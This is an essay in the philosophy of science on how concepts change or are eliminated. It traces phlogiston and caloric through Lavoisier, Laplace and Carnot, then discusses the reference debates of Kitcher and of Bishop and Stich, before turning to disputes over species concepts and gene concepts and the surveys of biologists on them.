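Antoine Lavoisier did not start out as an opponent of phlogiston. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes how Lavoisier heated phosphorus and sulphur with a burning glass in an inverted jar over water. Both substances gained weight, and the volume of air in the jar decreased. In three sealed notes to the French Academy, he proposed first that phosphorus absorbs air when it burns, then that it also releases phlogiston, and finally that he could describe the whole process without mentioning phlogiston.

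In August 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was four or five times as good as ordinary air by his test of air quality. He thought the calx had drawn phlogiston out of the air in the vessel, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier repeated the experiment and concluded that mercury had taken up the gas when it formed the calx, and that heating the calx released it. He later named the gas oxygen, or "acid-former", because he believed it made acids acidic.

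Priestley's best counter-argument came in 1783. He heated the calx of lead in inflammable air, now called hydrogen, which he then took to be phlogiston itself. The calx turned into lead and the gas disappeared, as if the calx had absorbed phlogiston. But Henry Cavendish had found that a spark turns a mixture of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air (oxygen) into water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. In Priestley's experiment, oxygen from the calx must have combined with the inflammable air to make water, which Priestley had missed because he had collected his gas over water. He repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water.

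Two years later, Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings and weighed everything before and after. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 of a pound of oxygen. The correct figure is about 0.888, but the demonstration convinced many of the chemists present. Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist who had worked out perhaps the best phlogiston theory of the late 1780s, conceded defeat in 1791.

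### Two descriptions of the same experiments

In 1784 Cavendish proposed a version of the phlogiston theory that could describe the new experiments almost as neatly as Lavoisier's theory. He took inflammable air to be water with extra phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air to be water that had lost its phlogiston.

| Experiment | Cavendish | Lavoisier |
|---|---|---|
| A spark turns the two gases into water | Phlogiston passes from one gas to the other, leaving only water | Hydrogen combines with oxygen |
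| Iron in water rusts and gives off inflammable air | Iron gives phlogiston to the water | Iron takes oxygen from the water and leaves hydrogen |
| Calx of lead becomes lead in inflammable air | The calx takes phlogiston from the gas and leaves water | The calx gives up oxygen, which combines with hydrogen |

Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* quotes Cavendish's remark that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which theory was truer. One can even make the weights balance by supposing that phlogiston weighs nothing and that the 8 grams gained by 100 grams of mercury are water, which entered the metal as its phlogiston left.

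Chang sees no contradictions in Cavendish's theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman find several inconsistent theories in the same paper, and note that Cavendish, an outstanding expert on weighing, did not analyse these experiments by weight. They also think it matters that chemists could collect and weigh oxygen, while nobody could find phlogiston in the substances supposed to contain it. This difference seems the better reason to prefer Lavoisier's description, because the table alone provides no reason to prefer it.

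### Kitcher on Priestley's words

Priestley said that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air. Whether he was right depends on what "dephlogisticated air" refers to. If it means "air without its phlogiston", it refers to nothing. But if it refers to the gas he had in front of him, his claim was true, because things do burn better in that gas.

*The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) explains and criticizes Philip Kitcher's solution, which is to ask what each use of the phrase referred to. Kitcher thinks a speaker can fix a word's reference on a particular occasion in three ways.

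- **Description:** The speaker intends to refer to whatever fits a certain description.
- **Baptism:** The speaker intends to refer to a particular thing that is present.
- **Conformity:** The speaker intends to refer to whatever other people, or the speaker at an earlier time, used the word for.

Priestley sometimes used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air from which phlogiston, the substance supposedly emitted by burning bodies, had been removed. Phlogiston does not exist, so on those occasions the phrase referred to nothing. At other times he meant the gas that he and his mice had breathed, which was oxygen. The phrase's reference potential is the set of all these ways of fixing its reference. Kitcher can therefore credit Priestley with discovering truths about oxygen without treating his theory as true.

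In *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, Thorsteinsson (2017) raises the problem that philosophers choose in hindsight which beliefs fix reference. Suppose Priestley points to a jar and says, "This is dephlogisticated air, so a mouse will live longer in it." He is pointing and describing at once, and has no idea that the description might not fit what he is pointing to. We let the pointing fix the reference because we know that the jar contained something and that the description fits nothing. Thorsteinsson uses Field's idea of partial reference to avoid the problem. That seems closer to Priestley's situation, since nothing he intended would have settled whether the pointing or the description fixed the reference.

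Kitcher's distinction works well for some values. Priestley thought that his new gas, which he called dephlogisticated air, might one day become a fashionable luxury. A customer who ordered a jar of it would have received oxygen and been satisfied, even though the theory behind the name was wrong.

Suppose that in 1780 a hospital's governors ordered the staff to keep the air in its wards as free of phlogiston as possible. Nobody could point to any phlogiston, but the staff could use Priestley's test, which in effect measures oxygen. They could have gone on using it after 1791 without deciding what "phlogiston" had referred to. But the governors presumably wanted air that wouldn't harm the patients, and the test would have served only part of that purpose because it can't detect germs.

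In *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, Hricko (2016) argues that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, but that it would distort the past to say it referred to free electrons. Blumenthal and Ladyman reply, in effect, that hardly anyone held the hydrogen view for long. Only Kirwan defended it throughout the period from 1782 to the end of the 1780s, and he also thought that phlogiston was present in metals, sulphur and phosphorus, which contain no hydrogen.

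### Whether chemists gave up phlogiston too early

Chang argues that no philosopher has explained why chemists ought to have switched from phlogiston to Lavoisier's theory when they did. He mainly objects that philosophers count the failures of the phlogiston theories but overlook those of Lavoisier's theory.

Lavoisier thought that oxygen gas was a compound of an "oxygen base" and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. In his theory, when something burns, the base combines with the fuel and the caloric escapes, which makes the fire hot. But gunpowder burns without air because it contains the oxygen it needs in solid form. Burning charcoal also produces a gas, which should have retained its caloric, yet charcoal fires are hot. Lavoisier was also wrong about acids. He expected chemists to extract oxygen from muriatic (hydrochloric) acid, which contains none.

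Chang is right that the two sides should be judged by the same standard. Some people at the time also noticed how much the new theory had in common with the old one. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who preferred the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was the same thing "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire".

In his later book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Chang goes further and argues that science would have benefited if chemists had kept both theories. Kusch reports that Chang thinks the phlogiston theory could have led more quickly to the study of energy, and perhaps to the discovery of cathode rays and radioactivity. Chang expects that the concept would eventually have split into something like chemical energy and something like the electron. On this view, later concepts took over phlogiston's role, but only after a delay.

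Kusch objects that chemists had no single phlogiston theory to keep. Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley disagreed about what phlogiston was, and most of the ideas linking it to electricity conflicted with their views. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on that link, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that by the end the rival theories reliably shared only the word "phlogiston". They also reject reading phlogiston as energy, because phlogistonists thought it was a substance and a component of other substances.

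The two sides also disagree about how many chemists held out. Chang lists 24 who resisted Lavoisier or stayed neutral. Kusch points out that three of them had died by 1786, and that one of the supposed neutrals, Claude-Louis Berthollet, had helped Lavoisier write the reply to Kirwan. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, and another 24 declared their support in the 1790s. Six continued to resist.

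Kusch thinks that a chemist watching from a distance, unable to repeat every experiment, had excellent reasons to side with Lavoisier, because a dispute over calx of mercury had shown whose reports to trust. In the early 1790s, German phlogistonists claimed that freshly made calx gives off no oxygen and that Lavoisier had used damp samples. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin heated fresh calx in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including students of his opponents, and collected the gas. Some of the calx had come from the opponents themselves, who gave in within months.

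Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, takes a middle position, arguing that it was rational for chemists to eliminate phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it, though he doubts that keeping it would have brought the benefits Chang expects. If he is right, people who give up a concept may have no proof that they had to, and the case offers no guidance on whether to give one up in a similar situation.

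### How heat and temperature came apart

The theory of caloric relied on the distinction between how hot a body is and how much heat it contains, which took a long time to draw. In the seventeenth century, the members of the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, used thermometers constantly, but Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argue that they had a single concept where physicists now have two. On their account, the experimenters thought of hot and cold as powers that a source exerts on whatever is near it, and used the thermometer to observe the effects of those powers.

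Joseph Black separated the questions around 1760. He hung two similar glass vessels in a large hall at 47 °F, one holding water at 33 °F and the other ice at 32 °F. The water warmed by 7 degrees in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours, or 21 half-hours, to melt and reach 40 °F. If heat entered both vessels at the same rate, the ice took in enough to warm the same amount of water by 21 × 7, or 147 degrees. The thermometer showed a rise of only 8 degrees, so the other 139 degrees' worth had gone into melting the ice. Since a body can take in heat without getting any hotter, heat and temperature must be different quantities. (Carnap later used temperature as an example of how scientists make a vague concept exact.)

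Lavoisier and his colleagues named the substance of heat "caloric" in 1787. They thought its particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. The repulsion explained why bodies expand when heated. The theory also explained Black's missing heat as caloric that had become bound to the water and could no longer affect a thermometer.

### The speed of sound

The caloric theory's best-known success came from correcting a mistake in Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had calculated the speed as the square root of the ratio of the air's pressure to its density. At 0 °C, with a pressure of about 101,300 pascals and a density of about 1.293 kg per cubic metre, this gives about 280 metres per second, but the actual speed is about 331. Newton attributed the gap partly to solid particles in the air, which he supposed sound crosses instantly.

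Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, published a better explanation in 1816.

1. A sound wave squeezes and stretches the air, and it travels faster the more strongly the air resists. In Newton's calculation, squeezing air into 1 per cent less space raises its pressure by 1 per cent.
2. This is correct if the temperature stays the same. But squeezing air warms it, and in a sound wave the squeezing happens too fast for the heat to escape.
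3. Warmer air pushes harder, so the pressure rises by about 1.4 per cent.
4. The speed depends on the square root of this resistance. The corrected speed is therefore 280 × √1.4, or about 331 metres per second.

Laplace had only rough measurements of the figure of 1.4, and later ones brought the calculation closer to the observed speed.

Stathis Psillos, the selective realist, claims that successes like this one did not need caloric. None of the four steps involves a fluid, and a physicist today would accept them all. Psillos also stresses that the scientists involved were cautious. When Lavoisier and Laplace wrote about measuring heat in 1783, they left open whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles.

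In a paper on the caloric theory, Chang replied that caloric belongs in step 2. Laplace said that squeezing air warms it by forcing out caloric bound to the air's particles. Physicists now say that squeezing air does work on it, and that this work becomes energy of the molecules. Chang also doubts how much the caution shows. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he says that modern defenders of Lavoisier have mistaken routine caution about all unobservable things for a particular doubt about caloric.

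Psillos and Chang are answering different questions. Psillos is right that Laplace's calculation doesn't need caloric, since it can take as a fact that air gets warmer when compressed quickly, which anyone can observe. But Laplace did use caloric to explain that fact, as Chang says. A reader in 1816 who wanted to know what would survive could have done well by separating what Laplace had measured from how he explained it. That would have saved the calculation but not shown what would replace the explanation.

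### Where caloric's work went

Caloric theorists believed that caloric could not be created or destroyed. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept working, and the supply showed no sign of running out. In the 1840s James Joule warmed water by stirring it.

Warming water by stirring shows why one concept was no longer enough. If one cook heats a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 30 °C on a stove, and another warms the same amount by stirring it, the first has put in about 42,000 joules of heat and the second has put in no heat, only work. Yet the two pans of water end up in the same state, so one can't contain more heat than the other. Physicists therefore distinguish heat, which is energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one, from internal energy, which has increased by the same amount in both pans.

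Caloric was also used to explain a third thing, how steam engines do work. In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water mill. In his account, caloric does work as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and the same amount comes out at the bottom as went in at the top. Heat doesn't behave this way. If an ideal engine with a boiler at 500 kelvins and a condenser at 300 takes in 1,000 joules of heat, it does 400 joules of work and gives out only 600 joules of heat. But if we divide each amount of heat by the temperature at which it passes, we get 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin at the top and 600/300 = 2 at the bottom. This quantity is entropy, and an ideal engine gives out as much of it as it takes in. The physicist Hugh Callendar argued in 1911 that entropy was what Carnot had meant by caloric.

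If physicists had agreed with Callendar, textbooks might now say that caloric is real but that friction creates more of it. Instead they say that caloric doesn't exist, though the physics is the same either way. Caloric counts as a case of elimination if we look at what happened to the word, but its role in explanations was split among three quantities. The split matters more for value translation, because someone who wanted more caloric in a room, a boiler or an engine needs to know which of the three would now serve the purpose.

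### Why some words survive

The word "heat" outlived the caloric theory, even though it had once meant much the same as "caloric". This is partly because people had used the word long before anyone had a theory of heat. They could point to fires and hot stones to show what they meant, and they still needed the word to talk about everyday things like a warm room. Chemists had coined "caloric" as a technical term for the supposed fluid, so it had few other uses once they stopped believing in the fluid.

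That can't be the whole explanation, because "atom" was a technical word too. It comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept it after finding that atoms have parts. By then chemists had spent most of a century using atoms to work out the composition of compounds, and none of that work depended on whether atoms could be divided.

"Oxygen" is a closer comparison with "phlogiston". The name reflects a false theory of acids, and Lavoisier believed that the gas contained caloric. Chemists abandoned both beliefs but could still make and collect the gas in the same way. They also dropped "dephlogisticated air", although they could have kept it as a name for the same gas. Lavoisier and three colleagues had published a complete new system of chemical names in 1787, and chemists who adopted it no longer needed the old ones.

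A word seems more likely to survive if it is in everyday use, if people can reliably produce samples of what it names, and if much of its use doesn't depend on a theory. None of these factors alone determines whether it survives. Phlogistonists also had reliable procedures, such as turning the ash of tin back into metal.

### Why a theory of reference doesn't settle it

Bishop and Stich argue that philosophers can't do better by asking what the old words referred to, at least in the way they usually attempt it. They call this attempt a flight to reference, and it has three stages.

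1. The philosopher adopts a theory of what makes a word refer to something.
2. By that theory, the philosopher shows that a certain word refers to something, or that it refers to nothing.
3. The philosopher concludes that the thing exists, or that it doesn't.

The main example is whether beliefs and desires exist. Some philosophers think "belief" is a term in a folk theory of the mind, that the theory is badly wrong, and that a term in a badly wrong theory refers to nothing. They conclude that beliefs don't exist. William Lycan grants that the folk theory may be badly wrong, but he favours a causal theory of reference. Under that theory, "belief" will probably turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if the state has few of the features people expected, in which case beliefs exist. The two sides can agree on every fact about the brain and still reach opposite conclusions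 because they start from different theories of reference.

To get from the second stage to the third, both arguments need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle and say that any correct theory of reference must make it true. But the two theories give "belief" different referents, so at most one of them can make the principle true, and neither side has shown that its own theory does.

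Easy cases can't decide between the two theories of reference, because both correctly imply that "pig" refers to pigs. The theories differ over words like "phlogiston" and "belief", and to check them there we would already need to know whether phlogiston or beliefs exist, which is the question at issue. Kitcher suggested a different defence, that scientists also reason through things they haven't observed. Astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, predicted where it would appear, and found Neptune. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers relied on extraordinarily well-confirmed theories at every step, and that no theory of reference is nearly as well confirmed.

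This is a strong argument against using reference to decide what exists. It means that the hospital's governors couldn't have learned from a theory of reference whether to go on worrying about phlogiston, and would have had to ask what they were worried about. A historian can still use Kitcher's account of Priestley to explain which of Priestley's remarks other chemists could build on.

### Choosing the cases

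Philosophers have used the history of phlogiston to support nearly every view of scientific change, partly because they can choose which parts of it to examine. Kitcher judged the late phlogiston theory by Kirwan's version, which ended in contradictions. Chang says Kitcher should have looked at Cavendish's version. Each philosopher's choice supports his own argument, though neither choice is dishonest.

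Gouvêa and Brigandt report Jutta Schickore's view that the past is more useful for reshaping the categories scholars bring to it than for testing their theories. A single case is enough for this more modest use. Caloric, for example, shows that "eliminated" and "split" can describe the same episode.

To estimate how often concepts survive, one can check every entry on an old list. Lavoisier's 1789 textbook contains a table of 33 simple substances. Chemists still count 23 of them as elements, including oxygen, sulphur and gold, and later isolated a 24th, his "boracic radical", as boron. Five more, such as lime and magnesia, are real but turned out to be compounds. Two were supposed to be what remains of certain acids once their oxygen is removed, but those acids contain no oxygen, so it is hard to say whether the two substances exist. Light exists but isn't a chemical substance. Caloric is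 the only clear case of elimination.

Stahl's list of basic substances gives a very different result. He had four: water and three kinds of earth, one of which was phlogiston. Water exists, though it is a compound, and chemists no longer believe in any of the three earths. The difference is not surprising, because Lavoisier listed substances that nobody had yet broken down, most of which he could weigh, while Stahl listed hidden ingredients he thought must be inside things. The town's wish for clean water is more like an entry on Lavoisier's list, and its wish to please the spirits is more like one on Stahl's.

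## Case studies and surveys of divided concepts, species and gene

Biologists have kept the words "species" and "gene" through changes of theory at least as large as the one in which chemists gave up both the phlogiston theory and the word, and they now use each word in several ways at once. Several researchers have asked living biologists how they would classify borderline cases, whereas historians can only guess what an eighteenth-century chemist would have done with one.

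### Species after Darwin

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming organisms, believed that God had created each species with its own distinctive traits, as Zimmer (2024) recounts. On this view a species has an essence, a set of traits that all its members have and nothing else has. (Historians disagree about how many naturalists before Darwin really believed in essences.)

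Darwin's theory conflicts with this in two ways. Members of a species vary, and natural selection works on the variation, so a trait that every member has today may be missing from their descendants. New species also branch off gradually from old ones, so no mother among a living giraffe's ancestors belonged to a clearly different species from her offspring.

Darwin concluded that the term "species" was "arbitrarily given, for the sake of convenience" (quoted in Scientific American's *What Is a Species?*), yet he used it in the title of *On the Origin of Species*. He could keep using it because naturalists mostly agreed about which animals were lions and which were tigers, even when they disagreed about what a species was. *How to Teach about What Is a Species* opens with his remark that no definition had satisfied all naturalists, although each of them "knows vaguely what he means".

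Philosophers distinguish species taxa, which are particular groups such as lions, from the species category, which is the rank that all such groups are supposed to share. Darwin doubted the category but still accepted the taxa. Someone who loves lions can do the same. But someone who wants as few species as possible to go extinct needs the category to know which groups to count.

### Three ways to count bears

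Biologists have proposed dozens of definitions of the category. Three of the best known are these.

- In the biological concept, which the ornithologist Ernst Mayr made famous in 1942, a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders.
- In the most common version of the phylogenetic concept, a species is the smallest group with a shared ancestry that taxonomists can tell apart from all others by some fixed trait.
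- In the ecological concept, a species is a lineage with its own niche, or way of making a living.

Polar bears and brown bears separated about half a million years ago, but Zimmer reports that they have interbred several times since and that about 10 per cent of brown bear DNA comes from polar bears. They count as one species under a strict reading of the biological species concept, but as two under the ecological concept, because polar bears hunt seals in the Arctic and brown bears have adapted to life further south.

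The phylogenetic concept might give three species. The brown bears of Kodiak Island, off Alaska, have lived apart from other bears for about 12,000 years. If every Kodiak bear has a genetic marker that no other bear has, they are a separate species under this concept, even though they live much like other coastal brown bears and could breed with them.

Most biologists who favour Mayr's concept allow for some interbreeding and still count polar bears and brown bears as two species. But they have to decide how much interbreeding to allow, and his definition gives no threshold. If nothing determines which concept "species" stands for, then under Field's rule for partial denotation, "polar bears and brown bears are different species" is neither true nor false.

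Suppose a government had promised to let no species of bear die out. If species are defined strictly by whether groups can interbreed, it could keep its promise while every polar bear died, as long as brown bears survived, because the two can interbreed. Almost everyone who wanted the promise would reject that outcome, so they must have cared about something besides interbreeding.

### Whether one concept lies behind the others

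The biologist Kevin de Queiroz proposes that a species is a separately evolving lineage, meaning a line of populations that continues through time apart from other such lines. After two lineages separate, they usually come to look different, occupy different niches and lose the ability to interbreed. These changes can happen in any order and may take a very long time. Each rival concept defines a species by one of them. De Queiroz treats all the changes as evidence that lineages have separated, and thinks his colleagues have mistaken this evidence for definitions.

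The zoologist Zachos accepts this and regards about 30 other concepts as criteria for identifying lineages. The proposal works well for the bears, which are two lineages that sometimes exchange genes. It can also include organisms that never mate, such as the New Mexico whiptail, an all-female lizard that *Defining ‘species’ is a fuzzy art*, in Science News, gives as a hard case.

De Queiroz may have found what all species have in common, but his account is less helpful about where to draw the line between one species and two. Christophe Dufresnes, who studies European frogs, estimates that two groups need about six million years apart before they can no longer interbreed. For much of that time, two taxonomists could agree on everything about the frogs' history and still disagree about whether they were looking at one species or two. *One species or four?*, about South American fishes, argues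 that even complete knowledge of the animals would not settle this sort of disagreement. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2021), in *Species, Concepts of*, suggest that the rank of species is probably a man-made cut-off, which biologists might agree on so that they can communicate. That seems right, and a conservationist who wants to count species does need such a cut-off.

Kitcher and the philosopher John Dupré argued in the 1980s and 1990s for pluralism, the view that biologists don't need a single concept of species. Kitcher thinks that different questions require different groupings of organisms. A biologist who studies how a new trait spreads needs groups that exchange genes, while one who reconstructs the tree of life needs groups that share an ancestry. Both groupings exist in nature, and neither is the only correct one. Dupré also accepts groupings made for purposes outside science.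 For example, botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook has no use for a category that includes lilies.

In 1992 Marc Ereshefsky drew the more drastic conclusion that there is no single species category. He argued that the groups biologists call species are of several kinds, held together by different processes, and proposed replacing the word "species" with "biospecies", "phylospecies" and "ecospecies". Defenders of de Queiroz can answer that all three are lineages. Ereshefsky thinks these lineages are too different to form one category, since interbreeding holds some together and plays no part in others. He later accepted that biologists have practical reasons to keep the word "species", and he never doubted that particular groups such as lions exist.

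Pluralism is good advice for a biologist with a definite question. It is harder for the government that made the promise about bears to apply, because the government would first have to find out why people had wanted the promise.

### What biologists report

In *What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?*, Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević (2017) surveyed biologists to check philosophers' claims about them. They began with 20 randomly chosen universities, but only seven people completed the survey. In 2014 they instead asked heads of biology departments in the United States and the European Union to take it and pass it on. This time 193 biologists responded, though some didn't finish, and the sample probably favoured people who found the subject interesting.

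Nearly 84 per cent of respondents thought species is one of the basic concepts of biology, and 80 per cent thought no single species concept applies to every branch of it. About half thought a single concept wouldn't even be desirable. Of those who answered the question about which concept they used most often, 12 per cent said they used none.

Conix, Cuypers and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa*, surveyed 447 taxonomists, the specialists who decide which groups to recognise as species. The most popular concepts in the two surveys were as follows.

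| Concept | Pušić and colleagues, 155 answers | Conix and colleagues, 447 taxonomists |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 31.6% | 24.5% |
| Phylogenetic | 17.4% | 28.3% |
| Evolutionary | 9.0% | 24.1% |

The evolutionary concept is close to de Queiroz's. Zachos wrote in 2018 that all biologists seem to agree that species are separately evolving lineages, but that claim is hard to reconcile with these figures. He could reply that many respondents named the criterion they use rather than what they think a species is.

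The first survey's figures imply that two respondents picked at random would give different answers about five times in six. Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, also found that two randomly chosen researchers would most likely disagree about the nature of species. Zimmer reports that they found 16 approaches in use. Experienced researchers agreed no more often than beginners did, but people with similar training who studied the same organism agreed more often. Stankowski and Ravinet don't regard the disagreement as a problem.

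The answers also cast doubt on the idea that pluralists can't believe in species. Of the 64 biologists who called species real entities and answered the question about a single concept, 48 said there wasn't one. (The text of the paper describes this the wrong way round, saying that over half of those who think species are real believe in a single concept. Its table shows 13 of 64.)

When asked to choose what species are, 84 of 170 biologists chose entities whose members all necessarily share one or more traits. This is surprising because it sounds like the essence that Darwin's theory was supposed to have removed. Only five chose "individuals", the answer many philosophers prefer. These philosophers mean that a species is a single thing spread out in space and time, with organisms as its parts. Pušić and colleagues acknowledge that biologists may not have known this meaning of the word, and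 a multiple-choice question is a poor test of whether they did.

### How taxonomists decide hard cases

Conix and colleagues also ran an experiment in which taxonomists each read three short abstracts announcing made-up new species of plant, frog and flatworm, and said whether they agreed that each one was a species. The abstracts varied slightly between participants. On average, about 28 per cent of participants disagreed with the majority of those who had read the same version.

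In one version of the flatworm abstract, the new group exchanged genes with its relatives. Supporters of the biological concept who read this version ought to have rejected the species, but the researchers' statistical model estimated that 63 per cent of them would accept it anyway. Gene exchange also affected acceptance by nearly the same amount among supporters of every concept. The kind of evidence mattered much more. In the frog case, a difference in mitochondrial DNA persuaded far more taxonomists than additional differences in body shape did.

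The researchers used the plant abstract to test whether taxonomists bend their classifications to protect organisms. They told some readers that the plant was threatened and others that it was abundant, but this made no difference overall to how readers classified it. A later, exploratory analysis suggested that taxonomists in low-income countries were more willing to recognise the threatened plant, but the researchers urge caution. Most readers found the plant easy to classify, which left less room for their values to affect the decision.

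The abstracts were short, and many readers judged organisms they didn't specialise in, so the figures may not match what taxonomists do at work. Still, the result suggests a risk for anyone translating a value that mentions species. If they asked taxonomists for a definition and applied it literally, they might well get a different list of species from the one the taxonomists would draw up.

### What depends on the count

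*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compares classifications of the same organisms under a phylogenetic species concept and under other concepts. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48 per cent more species. If the number of animals stays the same, the average population of a species falls by about a third. The effect across all organisms may be smaller, since biologists are more likely to reclassify a group when they suspect it should be split.

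The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List of threatened species. Under one of its rules, a species counts as vulnerable if it has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals and is declining fast enough. A lizard species with 24,000 adults, declining by a tenth every ten years, would have too many adults to meet this rule. If taxonomists split it into three species of 8,000 adults, each declining at that rate, all three would count as vulnerable, even though the total number of lizards hadn't changed.

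The specialists who compile the IUCN Red List don't all use the same species concept. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* reports that BirdLife International, which assesses birds, follows the biological concept, while two other groups have deliberately adopted the phylogenetic one. So apparent differences between threatened birds and threatened mammals may partly reflect different definitions of a species. Ornithologists have disagreed even about the barn owl, which one checklist treated as a single species and another as four. In 2021 they set up a committee of nine experts to settle such conflicts by voting, and it published a unified checklist in 2025.

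In August 2025, the IUCN's giraffe specialists recognised four species of giraffe (northern, reticulated, Masai and southern), where the IUCN had previously listed one species with nine subspecies. In 2024 there were about 117,000 giraffes, and the single species was classed as vulnerable. But war, poaching and habitat loss had reduced the northern giraffe so much that, according to Stephanie Fennessy of the Giraffe Conservation Foundation, it would rank among the world's most threatened large mammals if it were classed as a species.

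Imagine a woman died in 1990 and left money to make sure no species of giraffe died out. Until 2025, her trustees could have spent it all on southern giraffes, which are the most numerous. Now they have to help the northern ones too. If she wanted her grandchildren to be able to see a giraffe, helping the southern ones was enough and still is. If she wanted to preserve the variety among giraffes, the trustees should have been helping the northern ones all along, because biologists already knew they were distinctive.

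Coyne and Mayer (2024), in *Carl Zimmer on species and conservation*, similarly argue in general terms that people can conserve biological diversity whatever species concept they use, and that it is misguided to think species are what must be conserved. They are probably right about what most conservationists care about. But diversity is harder to write into a law or a will than a list of species, and somebody has to decide which differences between animals count towards it.

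The United States Endangered Species Act of 1973 partly avoids the problem because it defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations. Officials can therefore protect a group of animals without first deciding whether it is a full species.

This didn't prevent a long dispute about the red wolf. The government had protected it since 1967, bred the last few in captivity and released their descendants in North Carolina from 1987. Geneticists then argued that it was a cross between grey wolves and coyotes, and opponents of protecting it used this as a reason to stop, since the act does not mention hybrids. Congress asked for an independent review, and in 2019 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the red wolf is a species. The wolves' ancestry would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to save an ancient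 lineage, but not to a North Carolina resident who wanted wolves in the forest to hunt deer and raccoons.

### From Mendel's factors to stretches of DNA

In 1866, Gregor Mendel explained the patterns of inheritance in his pea plants by supposing that each plant carried pairs of factors, one from each parent. He did not know what the factors were made of. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and wanted it to imply no hypothesis about what genes were made of. In the following years, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students showed that genes lie in a fixed order along the chromosomes.

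Until the 1950s, geneticists thought of the gene as a single unit that affected a trait, could mutate, and could be exchanged between chromosomes but not broken. Seymour Benzer, working with viruses that infect bacteria, then showed that these were different units. A mutation could change a tiny part of the stretch that affected a trait, and chromosomes could break within that stretch. Benzer proposed calling the three units the "cistron", "muton" and "recon", respectively. Biologists mostly kept using "gene" for something like the cistron, and the other two words fell out of use.

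By the early 1960s, biologists defined a gene as a stretch of DNA that coded for one protein chain, but that definition didn't last either. In 1977 they found that many genes contain long sections that the cell cuts out before making a protein. The cell can also join the remaining sections in different ways, so one fruit-fly gene could in principle yield 38,016 different proteins. Some genes lie inside others, and some produce RNA that never codes for a protein.

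Gouvêa and Brigandt report the view of Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian of science, that the vagueness of the phrase "gene action" helped geneticists from the 1930s onwards. The phrase suggested both a chemical reaction and an animal's purposeful act. This let them work on the questions they could answer before anyone knew what a gene was or how it worked. Biologists later replaced the phrase with "genetic program" and then "gene regulation".

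### A gene for a disease

Lenny Moss, a philosopher and former cell biologist, argued in *What Genes Can't Do* (2003) that biologists use two different concepts of the gene, which he called Gene-P and Gene-D. People identify a Gene-P by its effect on a trait, as in "a gene for blue eyes", and its DNA sequence may vary from case to case. They identify a Gene-D by its DNA sequence. It is a resource that cells can use in development, but it doesn't determine any trait by itself. Moss thought that much of the exaggerated talk about genes as blueprints came from conflating the two.

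Cystic fibrosis shows how much this can matter for a value. The many mutations that cause the disease are all in a stretch of DNA called *CFTR*, and "the gene for cystic fibrosis", as a Gene-P, is any one of them. The Gene-D is *CFTR* itself, which healthy people also have. It codes for a channel that lets chloride pass in and out of cells. Suppose parents want a child without "the cystic fibrosis gene", and someone translates that phrase as *CFTR*. A child with no working *CFTR* would have the disease the parents wanted to avoid.

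Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and Rob Knight surveyed biologists at the University of Sydney to test whether those in different fields think about genes differently. In 2004 they reported tentative support for some of their hypotheses about such differences. A survey at one university can't establish much more, but the result fits Brigandt's account, in which classical and molecular geneticists used "gene" for different purposes. Stotz and Griffiths concluded that philosophers shouldn't try to find the one correct concept behind the word.

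### When a word can keep several meanings

Philipp Haueis describes concepts like these as patchworks. A patch is one established use of a word, and he characterises it by the things it applies to, the technique scientists use, the property they want to detect and the scale at which they work. His example of hardness shows how patches are related. Mineralogists test a stone by seeing what scratches it, and engineers test steel by pressing a small ball into it and measuring the dent. The tests measure different properties, and a material's ranking on one doesn't determine its ranking on the other. But both follow the general strategy of seeing how well a material resists a mechanical force.

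Scientists can reasonably keep such a word as long as, in each patch, the technique is reliable for the things they apply it to, the property doesn't vary too much among those things, and the property helps scientists achieve their aims. In parts of the brain, the concept of a cortical column met none of these conditions. By contrast, some philosophers favour selective elimination, which means dropping an ambiguous word only in the fields where it causes trouble. Geneticists do something similar when they say "coding sequence" or "transcript" because "gene" would be unclear.

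"Species" looks like a reasonably good patchwork when biologists stick to one kind of organism. In Pušić and colleagues' survey, only 2 of the 19 microbiologists mostly used the biological species concept, which is unsurprising because bacteria don't mate. Ecologists used it far more often. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world’s species* also allows the criteria to vary between groups of organisms, but recommends consistency within a group where possible. Problems arise when two patches cover the same animals, as with the bears, or when somebody adds up species from different patches.

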